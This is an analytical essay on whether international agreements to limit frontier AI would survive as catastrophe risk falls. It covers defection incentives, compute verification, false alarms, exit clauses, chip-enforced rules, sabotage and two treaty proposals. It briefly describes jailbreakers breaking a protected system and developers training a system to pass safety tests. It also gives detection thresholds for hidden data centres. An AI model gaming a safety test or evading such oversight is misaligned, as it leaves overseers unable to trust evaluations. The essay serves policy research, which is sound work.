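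If A publishes the method, B crosses its cutoff too. The game then changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, because each party would gain 4 by racing alone, although each would lose 5 if both raced.

Keeping a safety method secret can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If A defects in secret and B joins the race on finding out, B races without the method. If each is equally likely to win, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if both had the method. Sharing the method therefore makes the world safer unless it more than doubles the chance of a race. For example, if A keeps the secret and has a 40 per cent chance of defecting, the overall risk is 8 per cent. Sharing would lower it to 7 per cent even if it raised the chance of a race to 70 per cent.

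A large enough safety improvement could make both parties prefer racing together to pausing together, leaving no agreement to defect from. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this deadlock and places it at very low risk, provided that winning is worth more than losing costs. If a win for A or B were worth 14 and defeat still cost 10, deadlock would begin below about 4 per cent, but the prisoner's dilemma would extend from there up to 22 per cent. If safety research reduced the risk gradually, the risk would have to pass through that whole range before reaching deadlock.

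Partners might also doubt the results a party shares. A party that wanted an excuse to leave could announce a breakthrough that didn't work, so the others would need to reproduce the result before changing their estimates.

### Signs that a party may be about to leave

A party preparing to defect may change its behaviour before it breaks any rule, for example by publishing a lower official estimate of the danger. Its partners would then need to check whether it had learned something new or had only changed what it counted. Koessler and colleagues point out that an estimate covering 12 months leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop, and that assessors may exclude indirect harm.

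Changed definitions can also cause needless alarm. American regulators of rocket launches once limited the risk of harm from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Someone who compared only the numbers would think the regulators had more than tripled the acceptable risk, when the total had risen only from 90 to 100 in a million.

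Preparations to expand computing are easier to see. A specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that outsiders can follow the construction of very large data centres through commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests finding hidden sites through the public statements and private records of specialised equipment suppliers. But a country may also build data centres because its businesses want more AI services, or because it fears that its partner will leave and wants to be ready.

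A party can start reading an agreement's restrictions more narrowly long before it leaves. The United States did so with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under the Reagan administration, more than a decade before it withdrew.

Resistance to inspection can look like routine problems. In the scheme Aarne and Petrie propose, AI chips would enforce the agreement's rules themselves and would need regular updates. A state might delay a stricter update until its rivals had installed theirs, or claim that chips hidden in a secret data centre had been lost in transit. Late updates and lost shipments also happen innocently. Several such signs together would justify questions and closer inspection, though none of them is evidence of a violation.

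### What inspectors could establish, and how fast

Wasil and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that verification should ideally give "early and reliable" warning. They call a warning early if it comes before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation would very probably be detected. Whether inspectors can meet that standard depends on where the violation happens.

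Declared data centres are easier to monitor than undeclared ones. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic could reveal a forbidden training run in progress, and rerunning part of a declared job would expose a false declaration afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible, since inspectors could have the whole site switched off as a last resort. They also think tracking new chips is feasible, because only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

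Hidden data centres are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of these centres in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
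| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their dividing line rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They initially assume no concealment. If a state hides its data centres, they cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

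Accounting for chips puts an upper limit on how many could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The difference between the low and high estimates would fill 13 data centres of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

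The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. In Plan A, summarised in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A million missing chips out of 20 million would be about 5 per cent, over three times the 1.5 per cent left unlocated in Plan A's estimate. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the same team, reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

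Progress in AI makes the search harder every year. RAND finds that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a little over two years from now, a violation that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take only 10,000, which is about the number below which satellites stop being useful.

Forbidden research may leave even less evidence. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, it is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them. Investigators would depend on intercepted communications, informants, interviews and sting operations.

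People who work on a secret project may also report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) argues that whistleblowers would probably be effective, partly because those involved in a violation may themselves fear superintelligence. But that motive weakens as the risk falls. An engineer who would have reported a secret training run at a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe might keep quiet at 5 per cent, when the government has more reason to attempt such a run.

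Some of these methods could start much sooner than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), reliable monitoring of data centres would take a few years of serious effort because it needs special hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. An agreement signed in a hurry would therefore depend at first on whistleblowers and interviewees who are willing to talk.

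Even once the systems exist, the time to discovery would vary. Monitoring at a declared site could raise an alarm during a training run, and a large new data centre might be visible before anyone switched it on. A whistleblower might come forward in the first week or never. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what inspectors can find but not how long that takes, so their results can't show whether detection would be quick enough to deter a party from seeking a hidden head start.

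### False alarms

A system can meet Wasil and colleagues' definition of reliable and still accuse innocent parties. Cryptocurrency mines, for example, draw a large, steady supply of electricity just as data centres do, and Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 of them in the United States alone. An engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* described years of attempts to automatically flag unusual server or browser activity and said "we never really succeeded at that". *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise. A country outside the agreement could deliberately add to this if it wanted the agreement to fail.

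Even a good inspection system would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a party has a 2 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, and inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then 27 per cent. If two parties both comply for ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

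A state that abandoned the agreement over a false alarm, as Aarne and Petrie assume it would over a real violation, would start a race that nobody wanted. This danger grows as the residual risk falls, because the states need more confidence in each other to keep the halt. States A and B must each be 47 per cent sure that the other is complying when the risk is 30 per cent, and 80 per cent sure when it is 20 per cent. After the alarm, B is 73 per cent sure that A is complying, so the halt survives at a 30 per cent risk but fails at 20 per cent. Without an alarm, the halt would have lasted until the risk fell to about 17 per cent, but a single alarm can end it at 21 per cent.

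Governments sometimes act on mistaken alarms. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found.

If a second, independent check were as accurate as the first and also found a violation, the probability of cheating would rise from 27 to 87 per cent. If it found nothing, the probability would fall to about 4 per cent, and B could safely keep the halt even at a 20 per cent risk. However, the check takes time, and if the first alarm was right, the violator gains ground during it.

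## Terms that could keep an agreement in force as risk falls

If an agreement survives its false alarms, the parties still have to decide when to loosen its limits. In the earlier example, a large state considering a breakout gained by defecting once the risk fell below 20 per cent, while the world as a whole would gain only below about 2 per cent. If the parties keep the limits until the risk reaches 2 per cent, the state has a reason to defect throughout the fall from 20 per cent, which takes about 22 years if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the parties lift the limits at 20 per cent, nobody needs to defect, but the agreement permits development at ten times the risk the world should accept.

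Drafters can reduce this conflict but not remove it. A well-chosen condition for loosening the agreement leaves less to argue about, and other terms can lower the state's cutoff. With a cutoff of 5 per cent, the state would be tempted to defect for about nine years.

### Conditions for loosening the limits

A relaxation condition is a term that loosens or ends an agreement's limits once it is met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares several such conditions in a scenario where the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Meeting the condition raises the cap, probably in steps. No party in this scenario can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations.

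Finke judges each condition by four criteria. The condition should hold only when the danger has really fallen (accuracy), and everyone should be able to tell whether it holds (verifiability). It should also leave governments enough control over their own affairs (sovereignty) and resemble terms that have worked before (precedent).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
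|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties choose the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

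Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would give more weight to the other three criteria. A working agreement reduces that fear, so its parties may be irritated ten years later by a condition that suited them when they signed.

Only "progress in preparedness" scores high for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. A council of experts could judge it by estimating the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement, and end the agreement once the two estimates were close. (Finke's wording reverses the test, and would end the agreement while it was still lowering the risk substantially.) Comparing the two estimates suits the parties' incentives, because only the risk added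 by breaking out deters a party from doing so. But a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more willing to gamble. Finke therefore also considers giving the council a narrower job, such as deciding whether researchers have solved a published list of problems, as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems.

Past treaties offer few terms to copy. Finke surveyed the main nuclear and biological arms treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the agreements protecting the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

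Finke recommends agreeing on the cap first and on the conditions for relaxing it later. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. The parties would then have to approve those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before they were ready to accept limits. Unlike the convention, Finke's proposal would impose limits immediately, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

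This is sensible, since nobody could write a sound condition today, but the five-year date is the weak point. A party that had crossed its cutoff by then could end the agreement without breaking any rule, by rejecting every proposed condition and extension. Others who anticipated this would start preparing early, and Finke expects AI developers to do so under a fixed time limit if they doubt that the parties will renew it.

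Drafters could reverse the default, so that the limits stay until the parties agree on a condition. But then one very cautious government could keep them in place forever, and a government that saw no lawful way out might cheat. Finke suggests a variation in which a chosen subset of parties can approve the next phase, which would reduce the number of vetoes. The subset would have to include every state whose exit could break the agreement, because outvoting such a state does not change its incentive to leave.

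### Leaving by the rules

Most of the treaties in Finke's survey let a state leave after giving notice. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), between the United States and the Soviet Union, required six months' notice and a claim that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised the state's supreme interests. The treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a state at war cannot leave until the conflict ends. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, a state could leave without giving a reason once a minimum term had passed, and one state's notice ended the treaty for everyone, as Japan's did.

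A fall in the risk of catastrophe hardly jeopardises a state's supreme interests, so the wording of a clause like START's would not permit a party to withdraw merely because it wanted to race. But the departing state decides for itself whether the clause's condition is met, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. Many other members still don't recognise its departure, but North Korea has not returned.

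An agreement without an exit clause is harder to leave. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change. A relaxation condition in the agreement would show that they had foreseen a fall in risk. Finke thinks a state would have a stronger claim if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

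That possibility is Finke's main reason for including an exit clause and the basis for its four-month notice period. Finke considers a case where an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice as soon as building started could resume development before the outsider was ready. About seven in ten of a sample of 86 international agreements had longer notice periods. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could develop advanced AI.

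The withdrawal clause matters most to the frontrunner. Suppose two states each value winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement and regard defeat as worthless. If one of them would have an even chance in an open race, leaving openly is worth at most 0.75 times as much as the agreement, so it would never use the clause to race. If the other has a lead that gives it an 80 per cent chance, leaving openly is worth 1.2 times as much before allowing for catastrophe, so it would gain by leaving once the risk of catastrophe fell below 17 per cent. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a notice period that binds both sides equally would leave that lead intact. The parties could instead agree that a notice frees everyone else at once while the departing state stays bound for four months. That would take away much of its lead, but the race would start sooner.

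### When the parties aim at the measure

Once an agreement names a condition for relaxing its terms, people with money at stake will work to meet it whether or not they make anything safer. Finke expects AI companies to do this, and expects opponents of relaxation to try to stop the condition from being met even after the danger has gone.

If an agreement loosened its limits after a period without AI-related incidents, both companies and opponents of loosening could manipulate the record. Companies could keep quiet about accidents or blame them on the customer, and opponents could cause incidents. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a few more would not look odd. Finke nevertheless rates this condition high for verifiability, which seems generous because it can be hard to tell whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused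 the harm. A few years with no incidents under strict limits would also be little evidence of what would happen without them.

Direct tests of safety have a similar weakness. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. Many succeeded in some cases, but none succeeded in all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked in every case. A treaty that required only the first result would have loosened its limits for a system that was still vulnerable.

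Even a system with a perfect test score could still be attacked successfully many times. If testers attack a system for 3,000 hours without success, standard statistics give 95 per cent confidence that attacks succeed less than once per 1,000 hours. A widely used system might face a million hours of attack in a year, so up to 1,000 attacks could succeed. The real figure could be worse, because a developer that knows the test will train its system to pass it.

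Loosening restrictions in small steps limits the damage if somebody games the condition for loosening them, provided the parties can reverse a step. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet", a rule built into AI chips under which restrictions can only become looser. It would reassure users that nobody could later impose abusive rules on them. But if an agreement's condition for loosening is uncertain, a ratchet would make every premature step permanent. It would also prevent the parties from tightening the limits when better methods made smaller amounts of computing dangerous.

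Small steps may help in another way, because a party that already enjoys some of the benefits of advanced AI has less to gain by leaving. For a state that values winning at 1.5 and has a 90 per cent chance of winning if it defects first, the cutoff is 26 per cent. If a partial loosening raises the agreement's value to that state from 1 to 1.2, but adds a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe under compliance, the cutoff falls to about 16 per cent. The loosening would backfire if it also brought everyone close to building superintelligence, since cheating briefly might then be enough to win.

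### Reducing the value of a head start

For the same state, faster detection that cut its chance of winning from 90 to 75 per cent would lower its cutoff from 26 to 11 per cent. Benefits that raised the value of compliance from 1 to 1.2 would have the same effect, as would penalties that reduced a defector's average payoff by 0.2. Any two of these measures together would remove the cutoff. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that combining several modest terms could keep a state in an agreement when no single term would.

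The main drawback of faster detection is intrusion, since inspectors who can see a training run may also see commercial and military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and policy work done now could reduce the cost and the security concerns before anyone negotiates a treaty. Its assessment of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons is less hopeful, because detailed regulation there faces severe political obstacles.

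Hardware could go further than inspectors by blocking violations as well as detecting them. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each AI chip a second processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. The parties could use these processors just to check one another's compliance, or they could program the chips to refuse forbidden work and to accept new rules only with the cryptographic signatures of all or most parties.

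Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on checking alone would probably be more stable than one whose rules are enforced through the chips themselves. A state that secretly found a way around enforced rules could gain a much larger lead than it could under checking alone, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. The rivals would need time to free their chips, and the cheat could refuse to sign the update that released them. Enforced rules do have the advantage that a government couldn't abandon them overnight. A state able to make its own chips could still leave by producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time and the others could react.

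Suppose the value of winning is 1.5. If getting around the rules gave a state a 95 per cent chance of winning, its cutoff would be 30 per cent. Under an agreement based on fast checks, its chance might be 55 per cent, and it would have no cutoff, meaning it wouldn't defect however low the risk fell. Defenders of enforced rules can reply that a state has to find a way around them first. If it had to tamper with each chip by hand, the violation would be slow and limited in scale. But Aarne and Petrie can't rule out a software flaw that would open huge numbers of chips at once.

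Careful manufacturing would make such flaws rarer. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, and a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. Those odds are a useful deterrent, though a determined state might accept them.

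If an agreement based on checking collapses, both sides own large numbers of unrestricted chips and can immediately turn them to forbidden work. The resulting race would be faster and more dangerous than it would have been under enforced rules. This makes deliberate defection less attractive, but a collapse caused by a mistake much worse.

Ordinary bargaining could also disrupt enforced rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version of the rules should expire, so that everyone has to install the latest one. If the parties then failed to agree on the next version, every chip would lock, and any party whose signature was essential could demand concessions in exchange for signing. They consider letting a majority extend the old version, or having the chips fall back on a basic set of rules that permits small computations. The fallback would be hard to build, and major states would probably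 not accept its limits for long.

### Making compliance worth more

Aarne and Petrie note that a leading state might refuse an equal agreement, and that the laggard could win it over with concessions. The same concessions could later keep a tempted party from defecting. They make compliance more valuable relative to winning, which lowers the party's cutoff for defecting. Sharing AI's benefits widely would also raise the world's own cutoff, narrowing the gap between the two.

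Sharing medicines or revenue rewards compliance without helping anyone to race, whereas sharing chips and research also changes who would win a race if the agreement failed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes this objection to a proposal under which China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and have access to all published algorithms. Forethought fears that China would then be in a far better position to win any race that followed.

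That is a serious disadvantage for the United States, but equality could still make the agreement last longer. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 to each state, and that defecting first would give the frontrunner a 90 per cent chance of winning and the laggard a 60 per cent chance. The frontrunner's cutoff is then 26 per cent, and the laggard has none. If sharing gives each of them a 75 per cent chance, both have a cutoff of 11 per cent. The laggard might now defect, but the agreement can survive until the risk falls to 11 per cent instead of 26 per cent.

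A joint project would do the most to keep an agreement in force, because all members would own the result. Finke argues that a single project could spend more on safety than companies that fear being overtaken. A state that left would also be less likely to win, because it would have to compete with everyone else's combined resources. The main objections are that governments have perhaps never cooperated this closely, and that a successful project might become more powerful than any of its members. Finke answers that the members could keep restricting the project, but they would still have to agree on when to tighten and loosen those restrictions. If the agreement could not end until a particular state had joined the project, that state could delay everyone by staying out.

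Parties may also defect because they fear whoever wins the AI race, and money can't remove that fear. Aarne and Petrie suggest two kinds of promise, which chips might one day help to verify. The parties could guarantee a balance of power, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage from AI. Or the frontrunner could guarantee other states' sovereignty by promising not to undermine their nuclear deterrents or deploy AI weapons that threaten them. A frontrunner would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it could keep its lead. The laggard has reason to hold out for a balance of power, because it would otherwise be too weak to object by the time somebody invented a weapon that the sovereignty guarantee didn't cover. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that both ideas are speculative.

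### Making defection cost more

Sanctions and sabotage have one apparent advantage over the fear of catastrophe, which is that safety research doesn't reduce the damage they do. If a defector expects to lose F in penalties whatever happens afterwards, its cutoff becomes

1 − (1 + F)/(Uq),

where U is again the value of winning and q the chance of it. With U at 1.5 and q at 0.9, an expected penalty of 0.1 lowers the cutoff from 26 to 19 per cent, and a penalty of 0.35 removes it.

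Economic sanctions could help keep a state in an agreement, but they work best if the state will still need trade when they begin to hurt. A government that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient within a year might see little harm in a trade embargo. Finke similarly argues that reputation is valuable only if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other.

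Sabotage acts on the defector's project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI before it succeeded. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think such sabotage would be relatively easy. If an attack had an even chance of stopping a breakout, and a successful attack left the defector with 0.8 of what it had under the agreement, the cutoff in the example would fall from 26 to 11 per cent.

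A state considering sabotage needs a target and a good reason to strike. Hidden data centres are hard to find, and if only 27 per cent of alarms were genuine, as in the earlier example, a state that attacked after every first alarm would hit an innocent party nearly three times out of four. The victim might retaliate with more than sabotage. A second check would prevent most of these mistakes but would cause some delay.

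A defender of sabotage can point out that a state has reason to stop a rival from dominating it even if the rival's AI is perfectly safe. This makes the threat of sabotage more durable than if it depended only on fear of a shared catastrophe from runaway AI. But the state must still prefer attacking to its other options when it has to carry out the threat, and one detailed plan shows how difficult that could be to guarantee.

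### Two plans for the endgame

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop development until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly for decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, would let AI advance slowly under joint supervision. The two agreements would therefore come under strain at different points.

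The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. A council initially made up of the United States and China governs the agreement, and the parties could change the thresholds later. Finke quotes three of the draft's conditions for ending the halt: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project.

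These conditions reflect the world's interests rather than those of the party most tempted to defect. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, but a government could easily be willing to defect at a higher risk. While the risk is between those two levels, the draft relies on keeping every party far from a finished system and on discouraging violations. Its measures include export controls on chips, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a forbidden project. These might well deter a small country. But if the United States or China defected, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders, and the other would have to do most of the enforcing.

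Scher and colleagues note that governments may support the halt even if they do not worry about AI escaping control, because it would also prevent mass unemployment, misuse by terrorists and threats to nuclear deterrence. These reasons would remain after a breakthrough in alignment. Scher and colleagues also expect models trained at the same threshold to become more capable as methods improve, so the council might have to tighten the limits when its members want to loosen them.

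Plan A starts from the view that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Companies must make their research public, and regulators can ban algorithms that look too dangerous, but the supply of chips keeps growing. Developers can therefore build more capable systems by making them larger. Forethought agrees that this is probably safer than relying on cleverer software, partly because people can read the larger systems' reasoning.

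This gives the parties steady benefits for complying, but it also increases what a defector could seize. Forethought estimates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The defector could also use all the banned algorithms, because their inventors would have had to publish them.

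Plan A would make defection ruinous. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need a regular encrypted signal from China to keep running. China would put its own data centres in Canada, and its chips would depend on signals from the United States. If one country broke the agreement, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and stop sending it signals, and the violator could do the same in return.

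Forethought doubts that a country would carry out a threat to destroy both sides' data centres if the other defected. If the United States defected, China could carry out the threat, which would certainly do enormous damage to its own economy, or it could join the race. Destruction would not improve China's chances in the race, because each country would keep some old computing power in storage, and the American advantage in what remained would rise from about 2:1 to 10:1. The threat is therefore believable only while China is convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would carry an unacceptable risk of an AI takeover. Forethought adds that presidents change and that public support for a slowdown may fade.

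An example shows how this could undermine the agreement. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, losing is worth 0.5, and a defector has a 90 per cent chance of winning. With no threat against it, the defector would break the agreement at any risk below 29 per cent. The victim has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so joining the race is worth 0.6 to it before allowing for catastrophe. If destroying the data centres would end the danger but leave the victim with only 0.4, it would carry out the threat only at a risk above 33 per cent, when the defector would have complied anyway. Below 29 per cent, where the threat is needed to deter defection, the victim would not carry it out.

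If retaliation left the victim with 0.55, the victim would retaliate at any risk above about 8 per cent, and the threat could keep the agreement in force for much longer. A punishment that does less harm to the party carrying it out may therefore deter better than a catastrophic one. Under Plan A, however, retaliation would become more destructive over time, because the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the violator from rebuilding, and these would eventually make up most of the economy.

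Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. Enforcement would then not depend on a victim who might be reluctant to retaliate, but mistakes would be far more dangerous. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its comments point out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The blog Bayesian Investor sees some hope that powerful AI could help states keep their commitments, but expects this ability to be weak when Plan A needs it.

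The same LessWrong essay objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. When American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method in the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they compromise. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better idea, and still considered transparency plus mutual vulnerability a significant improvement on the present. It may be an improvement, but disputes would become more frequent as the parties' estimates of the risk diverged, and each would occur under the threat of economic ruin.

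According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year at a constant rate. Individual authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political transformation that the policy requires.

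An agreement with a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten years could still be worth having if researchers used the time well. For Plan A, this depends on how dangerous the world would have been without it. Forethought argues that if extinction was 99 per cent likely without a deal, a faster race after a collapse can hardly make matters worse. But if extinction was 10 per cent likely, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the chips that had accumulated by the time the agreement collapsed could make the collapse much more dangerous than never having had the agreement.

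Undetectable cheating would test both plans. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asks what would happen if researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power, and both governments knew it. Each could then run such a system in secret. The agreement would last only if each government feared losing control enough to refrain even if its rival might not. That condition is much harder to meet, since in Roussel and colleagues' model a catastrophe must be far worse to justify pausing alone than pausing together.

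Forethought instead leans towards banning new chips and chip factories first, while letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that smaller, cleverer systems may reason in ways that people can't read. But the parties could allow more chips later if they found that they could reliably detect and punish violations. If they built the chips first and then found their safeguards inadequate, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that their economies depended on.
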